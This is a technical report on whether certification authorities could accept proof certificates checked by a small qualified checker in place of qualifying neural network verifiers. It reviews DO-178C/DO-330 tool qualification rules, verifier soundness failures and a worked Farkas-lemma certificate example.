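# Checking a Neural Network Verifier's Proofs Instead of Qualifying the Verifier: What Certification Precedent Supports

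## The proposal and the argument behind it

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained neural network and a property and tries to prove that the network has the property on every input in a stated set. It typically does this by computing bounds on what each layer can output and splitting the set into smaller pieces where the bounds are too loose, whereas testing covers only the inputs that are run. More than a dozen verifiers exist, most of them from universities. Their results would be valuable to makers of aircraft, trains and cars, who need an authority's approval before a product enters service.

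Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the standard form of the question. Given a network f, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs, the verifier has to decide whether Q(f(x)) is true for every input x that satisfies P. In ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, the network gives collision-avoidance advice to an aircraft. It receives five measurements (distance to an intruder, angles, speeds) and picks one of five advisories: a strong or weak turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". One property the system's engineers wrote down is that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and closing. Here P is a set of intervals on the five measurements, and Q is a constraint on the output scores.

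A verifier that reaches a conclusion gives one of two answers. If it finds an input that satisfies P and breaks Q, it prints that input, called a counterexample, and anyone can check it by running the network on it. If it concludes that no such input exists, it returns what this report calls a "holds" verdict. (Solver developers call it UNSAT, because the tool has shown that the description of a counterexample is unsatisfiable.) A bare "holds" verdict gives a second party nothing to run, and sampling cannot confirm it. A grid of a thousand values for each of the five ACAS Xu inputs has 10^15 points. Testing a million of them a second would take about thirty years and would still miss everything between the grid points.

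The rules of the field's annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), have the same asymmetry. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the organisers generally do not know the right answer to a query in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must therefore prove it by supplying an input that violates the property. Tools gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for an incorrect one.

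In the 2026 round, the organisers ran the submitted counterexamples through one fixed version of a standard execution engine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that an input extremely close to the boundary may violate the property under one implementation's arithmetic and satisfy it under another's. For most "holds" verdicts, the contest has no comparable test, only the fact that no other entrant found a counterexample.

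### Wrong "holds" verdicts on record

The clearest evidence that verifiers return wrong "holds" verdicts comes from *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built to catch them. The researchers trained 26 small networks to narrowly misclassify planted inputs but classify the surrounding inputs correctly, so that the usual attack algorithms would not find the planted ones. They then attacked each network much more intensively than usual (5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting points, plus a second suite of attacks) and kept the 206 counterexamples that no attack had found. Each of the 206 resulting queries has a known counterexample, so any "holds" verdict on them is false.

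Three of the four verifiers tested returned false verdicts. The table covers the five networks on which this happened. Where a cell has two figures, one is for a search that splits on neuron activations and the other is for a search that splits on inputs.

| Network (perturbation radius, input size) | Planted counterexamples | False "holds": α,β-CROWN | False "holds": NeuralSAT | False "holds": Marabou, 2023 version |
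|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling (0.2, 3×5×5) | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling (0.5, 1×5×5) | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh activation (0.2, 3×5×5) | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer (0.2, 1×5×5) | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer (0.2, 3×5×5) | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use to compute their bounds. The library treated every pooling window as if it moved by its own width. In these networks the windows did not, so it returned wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the fault. The two verifiers come from different universities but gave the same ten false verdicts, so comparing one with the other would not have revealed the errors. Safety engineers use the term "common cause" for a shared component, assumption or author that can make two programs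 wrong in the same way. Marabou's developers suspected that its errors came from its interaction with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation engine, but did not establish the cause.

These figures are not failure rates, because the networks are tiny and the data are random. No tool returned a false verdict on 21 of the 26 networks, and the fourth verifier, PyRAT, returned none at all, though it did not support the vision transformers. But α,β-CROWN won the competition in both 2025 and 2026, and only a purpose-built test exposed the fault in its library.

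Marabou's trouble with vision transformers had already surfaced in competition. In the 2023 round, as Zhou and colleagues recount, its team claimed to have proved 100% of a vision-transformer benchmark, and no rival could produce a counterexample. The claim later turned out to be unsound, again because of the way the tool used an external solver. (A method or tool is sound if it never asserts a claim that may be false.)

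The competition still uses a vision-transformer benchmark from that year. In 2026 a tool named ACT, from the University of New South Wales, returned "holds" on all 200 of the benchmark's queries and received full marks. The overall winner proved 123, and no entrant found a counterexample. ACT may be right, and its developers have built in a comparison of sampled runs with computed bounds to expose unsound results. But a reader cannot tell this result from the 2023 one by the published scores.

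SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, samples the network and searches for the extremes of its output. If the extremes it finds satisfy the property, it reports "holds". Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still got credit for nine such verdicts on a benchmark of image-generating networks, one more than any other tool.

The competition's penalty counts cover missing counterexamples as well as wrong verdicts. Ladner and colleagues list 955 incorrect results for a tool named Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. Agate's author attributes part of its poor showing to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that NeuralSAT and CORA incurred penalties in an earlier round over their output format, although they had identified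 the answers correctly. The 2026 SoundnessBench penalties, eight in 60 queries for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN, are ambiguous in the same way, so the planted counterexamples remain the firmer evidence.

### Certification in outline

This matters more when a company wants to use a "holds" verdict as evidence that an aircraft is safe. The company, called the applicant, has to convince a certification authority, the public body that decides whether a design is airworthy. That authority is the FAA in the United States, EASA in the European Union, and Transport Canada in Canada. For software on commercial aircraft, the authorities rely mainly on DO-178C, which the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE developed jointly and issued in December 2011.

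DO-178C sets objectives and largely lets the applicant choose how to meet them. The number of objectives that apply depends on the software level, which follows from the worst effect a software fault could have. *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (Cofer, 2015), a talk from the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, describes five levels. At level A, a failure is catastrophic. At level B, it is hazardous and may cause serious injuries, and at level C, it significantly reduces safety margins. At level D, it has minor effects, such as annoyance to the crew, and at level E, it has no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives. When an authority accepts that an activity satisfies an objective, the applicant earns certification credit for it.

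Applicants do much of this work with software tools, and tools have bugs. Tool qualification earns certification credit for a tool whose output nobody otherwise verifies. According to Cofer, it is meant to give at least as much confidence as the work that the tool eliminates, reduces or automates. The effort required depends on which of five tool qualification levels, defined in the companion document DO-330, applies. The credit applies to only one project, so a vendor cannot strictly sell a "qualified" tool. *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a guide from AdaCore, which sells tools to this market, recommends the word "qualifiable" instead.

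Neural network verifiers are awkward candidates for qualification. Their developers rewrite them from one competition to the next, and many of the tools depend on large amounts of third-party code, including PyTorch and GPU libraries, Gurobi, and MATLAB. Two people produced Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It drew no penalties, which is some reassurance, but less than it would be if the organisers had known the correct answers.

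### The proposal and its five premises

The proposal is to leave the verifier unqualified and check what it produces. The verifier writes a proof certificate with each "holds" verdict, a file that lets another program confirm the verdict without repeating the search. That program, the checker, is small and independent of the verifier, and it accepts or rejects each certificate. However many bugs the verifier has, a correct checker will reject any certificate for a false verdict, because no valid one can exist.

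Isac, Barrett and colleagues developed the technique for neural networks in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). An error that a verifier finds is easy to confirm, but a report that no error exists could come from a flawed tool, so they added proof production to the verifier Marabou. They tried it on an airborne collision-avoidance system, where proof production succeeded in almost all cases with what they call minimal overhead.

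People who certify avionics had already considered this idea. In a 2015 talk, Cofer drew a model checker (a verifier for conventional designs) that emits a proof, and a proof checker that checks it. He asked whether one could qualify the proof checker instead, since it is smaller and simpler, and then asked, "What could go wrong?" He also considered having two independent model checkers check each other's outputs. He asked whether either would still need qualification, and answered "Probably".

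To persuade an authority, the proposal needs five premises.

1. If the applicant verifies a tool's output, the tool needs no qualification. Cofer lists "Is the output being verified?" among the questions that decide whether a tool needs qualifying at all, and AdaCore likewise treats qualification as a substitute for systematic verification of the output. This is a claim about the wording of the guidance, and it looks like the safest of the five. The word "verified" leaves room for dispute, however, about who must do the verifying and how.

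2. Checking a proof certificate counts as that verification. An engineer can review generated source code line by line, but a "holds" verdict is a single word, and a certificate may be far too long for anyone to read. The applicant is therefore asking the authority to accept one program's approval of another program's file. The approval must also establish the verdict itself. A checker that confirmed only that the file was well formed would verify nothing of interest. Without this premise the certificate is still useful to engineers, but the applicant has to qualify the verifier after all.

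3. The checker can earn trust at less cost than the verifier. Nobody verifies the checker's output, so the demand for qualification moves to the checker and does not go away. The saving depends on how small the trusted base is, meaning everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to imply a true verdict. That includes the code that reads the network file, the arithmetic and the mathematical description of each type of layer. Independence matters as much as size. A checker that borrowed its description of average pooling from auto_LiRPA could have accepted the same false verdicts that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT returned.

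4. The certificate concerns the network that the applicant will deploy and the property that safety requires. Verifiers work on a translation of the trained network into an exchange format, ONNX, whose documentation, as Cordeiro and colleagues complain, describes the convolution operation in one sentence and gives no mathematical definition. Verification may also assume exact real numbers where the implementation computes with rounded ones. The property has its own translation step: somebody has to turn "straight ahead and closing" into numerical intervals on the network's inputs. If that person gets an interval wrong, the checker will accept a perfectly good proof of the wrong statement.

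5. Verifiers can produce certificates for the networks that matter. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. The largest image classifier in the 2026 competition has 138 million, and α,β-CROWN returned "holds" on all 18 queries about it. Proof production on the first kind of network does not guarantee it on the second, and Zhou and colleagues observe that the existing proof-producing methods each belong to a specific verifier. Ladner and colleagues describe compulsory proofs of "holds" verdicts as a longer-term goal for the competition. In the regular track of 2026 the winner returned 1,982 such verdicts, under rules that required a certificate for none of them.

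## When checked output removes the need for qualification

The first premise depends on section 12.2.1 of DO-178C, which requires an applicant to qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process required by the standard and if nobody verifies the tool's output as section 6 specifies. The FAA and EASA have adopted this rule. The FAA's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts section 12.2 and DO-330 together as a method of tool qualification, and EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* refers European applicants to the same section.

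Whether checked output removes the need for qualification depends largely on what "verifies" means. Lawford's slide deck on tool qualification in three sets of standards, *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards*, quotes the definition in section 6: verification is a technical assessment of the outputs of the planning process, the development processes and the verification process itself. A "holds" verdict is an output of the verification process, so an applicant can verify it, just as they can verify source code.

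The verification can be automated. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) allows any combination of reviews, analyses and automated verification by other tools. Pothon, a consultant who trains companies in DO-178C, requires the combination to satisfy every objective that applies to the unqualified tool's output. The first premise holds if this condition is met.

### What a check on a verdict must confirm

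The second premise is less secure, because the rule is stricter for tools that check things than for tools that make things. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (FTP1055, 2020) sets out the cases. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a joint user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, wrote it because drone developers worried that qualification limited their choice of tools.

A tool needs no qualification if the applicant does not use it to show compliance with an objective. A tool that could insert an error into the software also needs no qualification if the applicant verifies its outputs independently of the tool. For a tool that could only miss an error, the independent verification must also include "confirmation of the activity the tool is eliminating, reducing, or automating". In all other cases, the applicant must qualify the tool.

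The paper does not explain the extra requirement, but the reason is easy to infer. A reviewer can compare generated source code with the design, regardless of how the generator produced it. A checking tool outputs only a report, sometimes a single word. A reviewer can confirm that the report exists and names the right file, but someone must repeat the analysis to find out whether it was correct. For most checking tools this makes the exemption worthless, since repeating the analysis by hand takes as much work as the tool was supposed to save.

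A proof certificate allows a checker to confirm a verifier's result without relying on the verifier. If the verifier has split the set of inputs into several hundred pieces and found an argument for each, the checker confirms that the pieces cover the whole set and that every argument is valid for this network and this property.

An authority might object that the verifier's activity was searching for a proof, which the checker never repeats. Pothon's account of section 12.2.1 suggests an answer, because it ties the use of a tool to an activity performed to satisfy a specific objective. Searching for a proof satisfies no objective in DO-178C, but showing that the software complies with a requirement does. On that reading, the relevant activity is showing compliance, and the checker does this in full. A program that examined only a random tenth of the pieces would leave the demonstration incomplete.

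FTP1055 also offers a shorter argument for the same conclusion. If the applicant's case for compliance cites only the checker's acceptance, the applicant is not using the verifier to show compliance. The engineers used the verifier only to find the certificate, and the certification credit comes from the checker however they found it. Section 12.2.1 therefore requires the applicant to qualify the checker instead. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) investigated this substitution for a conventional model checker in *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*.

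FTP1055 carries a notice that it is not official policy of RTCA, EUROCAE or any authority. Its wording is evidence of how practitioners read the rule. It does not discuss proofs, so applying that wording to certificates is an inference. The inference seems fair, but an applicant would need to get an authority's agreement to it early in the project.

### The criteria and the levels

Section 12.2.2 determines how demanding the qualification will be. It sorts tools by the harm that an undetected fault in them could do.

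A criterion 1 tool, such as a generator that turns design diagrams into source code, produces part of the airborne software and could therefore insert an error. A criterion 3 tool could only fail to detect an error. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) gives the example of a program that checks source code against the project's coding standard. Criterion 2 also covers tools that could only miss an error, but it applies when the applicant uses the tool's result to justify dropping or reducing other work, which may be verification that the tool does not automate or development work that could affect the airborne software.

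The criterion and the software level together give the tool qualification level (TQL). The FAA's circular contains every combination.

| Tool criterion | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (could insert an error) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 (could miss an error, and its result justifies dropping other work) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
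| 3 (could only miss an error) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The criterion 2 row matters most here. DO-178B, the previous edition, had only two classes, development tools and verification tools, and DO-178C split the second class in two. Pothon attributes the split to the standard's use of verification activities as successive filters for errors. If an applicant drops one activity because a tool has done well at another, there are fewer chances to catch errors the tool missed. The committee therefore raised the required qualification level for criterion 2 tools at software levels A and B, but at levels C and D they need only TQL-5.

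Neither a verifier nor a certificate checker writes any part of the network, so criterion 1 does not apply to them. The choice between criteria 2 and 3 depends on the credit that the applicant claims, and the same program can fall under either. The applicant's classification is subject to FAA review. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) instructs the agency's engineers to validate that the developer has assigned the correct TQL, given how the project uses the tool.

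### A qualified tool behind an unqualified one

FAQ D.7, in an appendix to DO-330, discusses how one might use a qualified tool to verify the outputs of an unqualified tool, which is the general form of this proposal. Pothon points out that the FAQs are supporting information and add no new guidance, but the answer to D.7 is still the closest the aviation documents come to a specification for this arrangement. The answer covers which objectives the qualified tool can satisfy, how the applicant configures it, whether one cause could make both tools wrong, and whether the unqualified tool could interfere with the qualified one.

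This idea is harder to apply to code generators because their output must meet many objectives. Generated source code has to comply with the low-level requirements and the architecture, follow the coding standard, remain traceable and contain nothing undocumented. Pothon concludes that a tool that checks all this may need more complex requirements than the generator itself. He reports success mainly with simple outputs such as configuration files and databases. A "holds" verdict is simpler still, because it is either true or false and no coding standard applies to it. Somebody has to show that the property expresses the safety requirement, with or without a certificate.

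FAQ D.7 describes two forms of "common cause avoidance". In the first, independent tool development, separate staff build the qualified tool in a separate development life cycle. These staff may work for the same organisation as the people who built the unqualified tool. The FAQ warns that demonstrating this independence may take more development records than qualification would normally need.

The other form is a dissimilar technical approach, in which the qualified tool uses a different method to get its answer. The FAQ compares this to solving an algebraic equation by one process and checking the answer by another. Certificate checking fits this description well. Finding a root of a polynomial may be hard, but substituting it back into the polynomial takes only arithmetic and catches a wrong root whatever error the solver made.

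Two tools that use different methods are still not dissimilar if they share parts. Pothon holds that dissimilar tools cannot share code components such as libraries, and he doubts that even two tools written in the same programming language are dissimilar, because they would share a compiler or interpreter. By his standard, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are not dissimilar because both use the auto_LiRPA library, and a checker that imported it would not be dissimilar from either. His point about languages looks too strict to apply literally, but it would count against a checker written in Python with PyTorch when the verifier is too.

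Protection against interference should be easier to arrange, because the verifier and the checker need to communicate only through a file. An applicant can run the checker afterwards, on a machine the verifier cannot access, and archive the certificate that the checker read.

An authority might still treat the verifier and the checker as one tool. Pothon describes such a case. An applicant generates the source code twice, with two different generators, and a comparison program checks that the versions agree. The first generator needs no qualification, because the other two programs verify its output. But the applicant has to qualify the second generator and the comparison program together, as what Pothon calls a tool collection, because agreement with the second version proves nothing unless that version is correct.

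A sound certificate checker rejects any certificate whose argument fails, so it does not rely on the verifier being correct, and the applicant does not have to qualify the verifier with it. If the checker relies on another program to read the network file or translate the property, and nobody checks that program's work, the applicant has to qualify that program along with the checker.

### Two unqualified tools that agree

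A simpler idea would be to run two verifiers without certificates and accept a "holds" verdict when both return it. DO-330 appears to leave this option open. Section 11.5 permits tool qualification methods that the document does not describe, if the applicant shows that they satisfy DO-330's objectives. According to Pothon, the section gives dissimilar tools as an example but does not define what an applicant gains by using them.

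Practitioners have not agreed on when checked output removes the need for qualification. Pothon recounts that the subject was controversial in the Forum for Aeronautical Software, whose members struggled to agree on an information paper, decided that the topic was beyond the group's scope, and withdrew the proposal. He published his analysis as a personal view. The Forum seems to have returned to the question later, since FTP1055 lists a topic paper on section 11.5 and dissimilar tools among its references.

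Pothon himself thinks that section 11.5 is the wrong place for the example. He argues that a second tool usually changes how the project verifies its software, so the applicant should go back to section 12.2 and ask which of the tools now needs qualification. He also says that unqualified tools earn no credit, however many are used, so at least one of the two verifiers has to be qualified.

Lawford, by contrast, suggests that under a literal reading of DO-330 and the automotive standard ISO 26262, two tools that check each other's answers may both not need qualification. But he calls his work preliminary, and Cofer answers "Probably" to the question of whether either tool would still need qualification. Practice also varies somewhat. Pothon knows of cases in which authorities accepted two unqualified programs, but the task was as simple as comparing two files.

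Pothon's argument is the stronger one for neural network verifiers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT returned ten of the same false verdicts on SoundnessBench, and these would have passed a test of agreement between the two. An applicant with a certificate checker can avoid the dispute, because the checker is qualified and its acceptance does not depend on two programs agreeing. The case can therefore proceed under section 12.2.1 and FAQ D.7 without relying on section 11.5.

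### A level A network, with and without certificates

Suppose an applicant has a collision-avoidance network at software level A and a "holds" verdict on the "clear of conflict" property. The purpose of the proof determines what the applicant has to qualify.

In the modest case, the applicant claims only that the network complies with this one requirement and still runs every planned test. The proof tool then falls under criterion 3, and the applicant qualifies the verifier at TQL-5 unless it produces certificates. If it does, the applicant qualifies the checker at TQL-5 instead, and the verifier needs no qualification.

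In the ambitious case, the applicant also cites the proof as a reason to drop some of the simulated encounters from the test programme. This brings in criterion 2, which requires TQL-4 at level A. If the verifier is left unqualified, the checker must be qualified at TQL-4 rather than TQL-5, because its acceptance of the proof is the justification for dropping the tests.

An authority may resist even a TQL-4 checker here. Pothon reads DO-330 as allowing no reduction in testing when an applicant uses an unqualified code generator, even if the applicant verifies all the generated code. His reason is that qualifying a generator can include work equivalent to the tests the applicant wants to skip, and without qualification nobody has done that work. This reason does not fully apply to a proof, because the proof covers every input in its set, including those the dropped encounters would have sampled,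 and a qualified checker has checked the proof. But the precedent is close enough that the applicant should expect an authority to raise the same objection.

### Whether the checker saves anything

For the modest case, an applicant may well ask whether certificates are worth the effort, because TQL-5 is undemanding. FTP1055 gives it 14 objectives, compared with 76 for TQL-1, and describes it as "a full black box approach" that requires no record of the tool's development. Lawford, using figures from Nick Tudor of D-RisQ, divides the 14 into six objectives for the tool's operational requirements and installation, four for liaison with the certifier, two for configuration management, and two for quality assurance.

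Much of the work is writing the Tool Operational Requirements, a document that states what the tool must do, and testing the tool. Another paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software quotes the central objective, which is that the functions and outputs of the installed tool comply with those requirements. Pothon confirms that an applicant can do all of this work without any data from the tool's developer. Cofer made a similar point to an audience of researchers, who he thinks imagine far stricter requirements for verification tools than certification sets.

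So an applicant could take α,β-CROWN as it is, specify the kinds of network and property it must handle correctly, and test it on queries with known answers, starting with the planted counterexamples of Zhou and colleagues. The certificate route involves the same 14 objectives for the checker. Somebody must also write the checker, get the verifier to produce certificates, and collect evidence against common causes, which may include development records that TQL-5 would not otherwise require. For a single project with one frozen version of one verifier and no plan to reduce testing, the objection looks correct, and qualifying the verifier is probably cheaper.

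Qualifying the verifier might also be a poor guarantee that its results are correct. The fault in auto_LiRPA affected only networks with an unusual arrangement of pooling windows, so tests on ordinary networks would have missed it. DO-330 requires the applicant, at every tool qualification level, to analyse how the tool's known problems affect its operational requirements. That analysis would now cover this fault, but it would not have helped before the fault was known. A checker also protects against undiscovered faults, but the rules give no extra credit for this, so it cannot by itself rebut an argument about cost.

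The economic case for the checker begins when the verifier changes. Pothon lists the conditions in section 11.2 of DO-330 for reusing a qualified tool without further work. These include that the tool's version, operational requirements and environment are unchanged and that the TQL is no higher than before. If the tool changes, the applicant has to analyse the impact and repeat any verification the change affects. The FAA's circular prescribes the same kind of analysis for verification tools qualified under DO-178B.

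Each new release of a neural network verifier may prove properties that the last one could not. With a qualified checker, the applicant can adopt a new release immediately, or try five verifiers on a difficult query and keep the certificate from whichever succeeds, without qualifying any of them. This saves less work if a retrained network contains a type of layer that the checker does not support, because the applicant then has to change and reverify the checker. And at TQL-5, much of the reverification may consist of rerunning an automated test suite.

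The difference is much larger at TQL-4. According to Lawford's figures, TQL-4 adds 24 objectives to the 14, mostly because it demands proper development requirements. The Tool Operational Requirements need to describe only the functions the user relies on, but Pothon explains that at TQL-4 a further set of requirements must describe every function in the tool and give more detail about its architecture. The applicant must also verify that the tool complies with them. Nobody has written such a document for a university verifier with several bounding methods, GPU code and a commercial optimiser, and it would be out of date by the next competition. Writing one for a checker of modest size is ordinary engineering. At TQL-4 the applicant must also consider whether the tools used to build and verify the checker need qualification, which is not required at TQL-5, according to the Forum for Aeronautical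 Software's *Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017).

| Level A network | Verifier qualified, no certificates | Checker qualified, verifier unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Proof serves only its own objective | Verifier at TQL-5: 14 objectives, no development data | Checker at TQL-5: 14 objectives |
| Proof also justifies dropping tests | Verifier at TQL-4: 38 objectives, with requirements for every function | Checker at TQL-4: 38 objectives, for a smaller program |
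| New release of the verifier | Impact analysis and reverification | No further qualification work if the checker can read its certificates |
| Second verifier for difficult queries | Another qualification | No further qualification work if the checker can read its certificates |
| Evidence against common causes | Not needed | Needed, possibly with development records |

Pothon describes several ways DO-330 lets an applicant avoid the TQL-4 burden on the verifier. The applicant can qualify it at TQL-5, give up the extra credit and still run the tests. The applicant can write the missing development data for a commercial tool. The applicant can also qualify the tool at TQL-5 and claim TQL-4 later, once its service history shows that the other verification activities never find anything. But building a service history requires a stable tool, and the verifiers have not been stable so far. Pothon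 also suggests qualifying two dissimilar tools at TQL-5 instead of one at TQL-4, which he thinks an authority might accept case by case.

Car makers instead follow ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, which explicitly gives credit when later steps catch a tool's errors. In Lawford's account, a developer first rates the tool's impact, which is TI2 unless there is an argument that a malfunction could neither introduce nor fail to detect an error. The developer then rates the confidence that something will prevent or detect the malfunction: TD1 for high, TD2 for medium and TD3 for anything less. The two ratings determine a tool confidence level (TCL), and a tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. Lawford places a tool rated TI2 and TD1 at TCL1, so a verifier whose false verdicts a checker will reliably reject should need no qualification. The checker's own output has no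 second checker, so unless later testing would expose its mistakes, the checker rates TD3 and falls into TCL3, the most demanding of the three levels.

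## What a proof certificate contains and what it costs

The economic case for a qualified checker depends on verifiers being able to write certificates. As far as Isac and colleagues knew, no neural network verifier could do this until they added the feature to Marabou in 2022. Their design, which much of the later work builds on, suits verifiers that turn a query into linear constraints and solve them with the Simplex algorithm, a standard method for deciding whether a set of linear equations and inequalities has a solution.

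### From a network to linear constraints

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is linear. A neuron multiplies the outputs of earlier neurons by fixed weights and adds the results and a constant. It then applies an activation function to the total, and only this step is non-linear. The most common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), has two phases, each of them linear. In its active phase it leaves a positive total unchanged, and in its inactive phase it replaces a negative total with zero.

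The verifier writes the weighted sums as equations and the condition on the network's inputs as bounds, then adds the negation of the property. Any solution to all of these constraints would be a counterexample, so the property holds if none exists.

Simplex cannot handle a ReLU directly, so the verifier first replaces each ReLU with linear inequalities that allow everything the ReLU can do and some things it cannot. If these looser constraints have no solution, the property holds. If Simplex finds a solution that no real ReLU would produce, the verifier picks a ReLU and splits the query in two, one for each phase. It keeps splitting until every piece has no solution or one yields a real counterexample.

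The certificate for a "holds" verdict is a tree with the same shape as this search. The root is the original query, each branching point is a split on one ReLU, and each leaf is a piece without a solution. The certificate also has to show why each leaf has no solution, and it does this using Farkas' lemma. By this lemma, a set of linear constraints has no solution if and only if one can multiply the constraints by suitable numbers and add them up to get an impossible statement, such as 0 ≥ 0.1. The multipliers of equations can have either sign, but those of inequalities cannot be negative. Finding the multipliers may take a long Simplex run, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

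### A worked example

Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(x − 0.5), and the output y = h1 − h2. The verifier has to prove that y < 0.6. This holds because y is 0 when x is negative, rises to 0.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 0.5. The verifier proves it by assuming y ≥ 0.6 and looking for a contradiction.

Looser constraints alone do not produce one. The tightest linear inequalities for h1 are h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x and h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2. The upper bound is the straight line between the two ends of the ReLU's graph. At x = 0.5, these inequalities allow h1 = 0.75, and the corresponding ones for h2 allow h2 = 0. That would make y = 0.75, so the verifier splits on h1.

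The table gives a multiplier for each constraint at the two leaves. Each constraint has everything moved to the left-hand side.

| Constraint | Where it comes from | Multiplier if h1 is active (x ≥ 0) | Multiplier if h1 is inactive (x ≤ 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| y − 0.6 ≥ 0 | Opposite of the claim | 1 | 1 |
| h1 − h2 − y = 0 | Output of the network | 1 | 1 |
| x − h1 = 0 | Active phase of h1 | 1 | not available |
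| −h1 = 0 | Inactive phase of h1 | not available | 1 |
| h2 − x + 0.5 ≥ 0 | A ReLU's output is at least its input | 1 | 0 |
| h2 ≥ 0 | A ReLU's output is never negative | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | −0.1 ≥ 0 | −0.6 ≥ 0 |

For the active leaf, the checker computes

(y − 0.6) + (h1 − h2 − y) + (x − h1) + (h2 − x + 0.5) = −0.1.

Every bracket on the left is zero or positive, so their sum cannot be negative. But all the variables cancel and leave −0.1, which means 0 ≥ 0.1. For the inactive leaf, the sum is

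(y − 0.6) + (h1 − h2 − y) + (−h1) + h2 = −0.6,

which means 0 ≥ 0.6. The checker also confirms that each constraint comes from the query or from the split, and that the two leaves cover both phases of h1. It does not need to know how Simplex found the multipliers or why the verifier chose h1. Nobody has to split on h2, because both contradictions hold whichever phase h2 is in.

If a bug changed the fifth multiplier in the active leaf from 1 to 2, the sum would become h2 − x + 0.4, which can be as high as 0.9 within the bounds on h2 and x. There would be no contradiction, so the checker would reject the certificate. If the claim were instead y < 0.5, which is false at x = 0.5, the original multipliers would give 0 ≥ 0, which is true, and by Farkas' lemma no other multipliers could produce a contradiction.

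Marabou stores the same argument more compactly. For each ReLU it adds a variable, a, equal to the output minus the input, which is never negative and is zero when the ReLU is active. All the inequalities then become bounds on single variables, a split changes only bounds, and a leaf needs just one multiplier per equation. The equations are A·V = 0 and the bounds are l ≤ V ≤ u. The checker multiplies the leaf's vector of multipliers, w, by A·V to get a sum of terms c·v. It then replaces each variable v with its upper bound if c is positive and its lower bound if c is negative, which gives the largest value the sum can reach. The equations require the sum to be zero, so a negative total proves that the constraints have no solution. Whenever the constraints have no solution, some w gives a negative total.

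The example has four equations in this form, where b2 is the input of h2 and k is a variable fixed at 0.5:

1. h1 − x − a1 = 0
2. h2 − b2 − a2 = 0
3. x − k − b2 = 0
4. h1 − h2 − y = 0

For the active leaf, the vector is (−1, 1, −1, 1), and the combination is a1 − a2 + k − y. Its largest value is 0 − 0 + 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. For the inactive leaf, the vector is (0, 0, 0, 1), and the largest value of h1 − h2 − y is −0.6. The certificate consists of one split and eight numbers.

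### Lemmas for tightened bounds

Every split can double the remaining work, so verifiers deduce tighter bounds to avoid splitting where possible. This also works for the example. Since y ≥ 0.6 and h2 ≥ 0, the fourth equation gives h1 ≥ 0.6. A ReLU with a positive output must be active, so h1 = x, and the arithmetic of the active leaf completes the proof without a split.

The first step of the deduction, h1 ≥ 0.6, combines only linear constraints, so a Farkas vector can justify it. The second step, that h1 is active, depends on the shape of the ReLU, which no combination of linear constraints captures. The certificate therefore records the second step as a lemma containing the starting bound, a Farkas vector for that bound, the new bound, and the rule that connects them. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list. Another rule, from Isac and colleagues, is that if a ReLU's output is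 at most 5, its input is also at most 5. The list is part of the trusted base, since one wrong rule could make the checker accept a false certificate.

A Simplex run may tighten bounds many thousands of times. For the linear steps, Marabou keeps only two vectors per variable, one for its current upper bound and one for its current lower bound, and updates them with each change. But it stores every ReLU lemma as soon as it derives it, whether or not the final proof will use that lemma.

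A short certificate is not guaranteed to exist. Deciding these queries is NP-complete, and Isac and colleagues point out that a method for always producing polynomial-size certificates would prove that NP = coNP, settling a major open problem in complexity theory. A certificate's size depends heavily on the number of splits, which *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes could be exponential in the number of neurons.

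### The first certificates for ACAS Xu

Certificates for small networks are large but usable. Isac and colleagues ran Marabou on four properties for each of 45 ACAS Xu networks, 180 queries in all, and it returned "holds" on 113. The certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, about 13,000 per query. Producing them added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took considerably less time than solving the queries.

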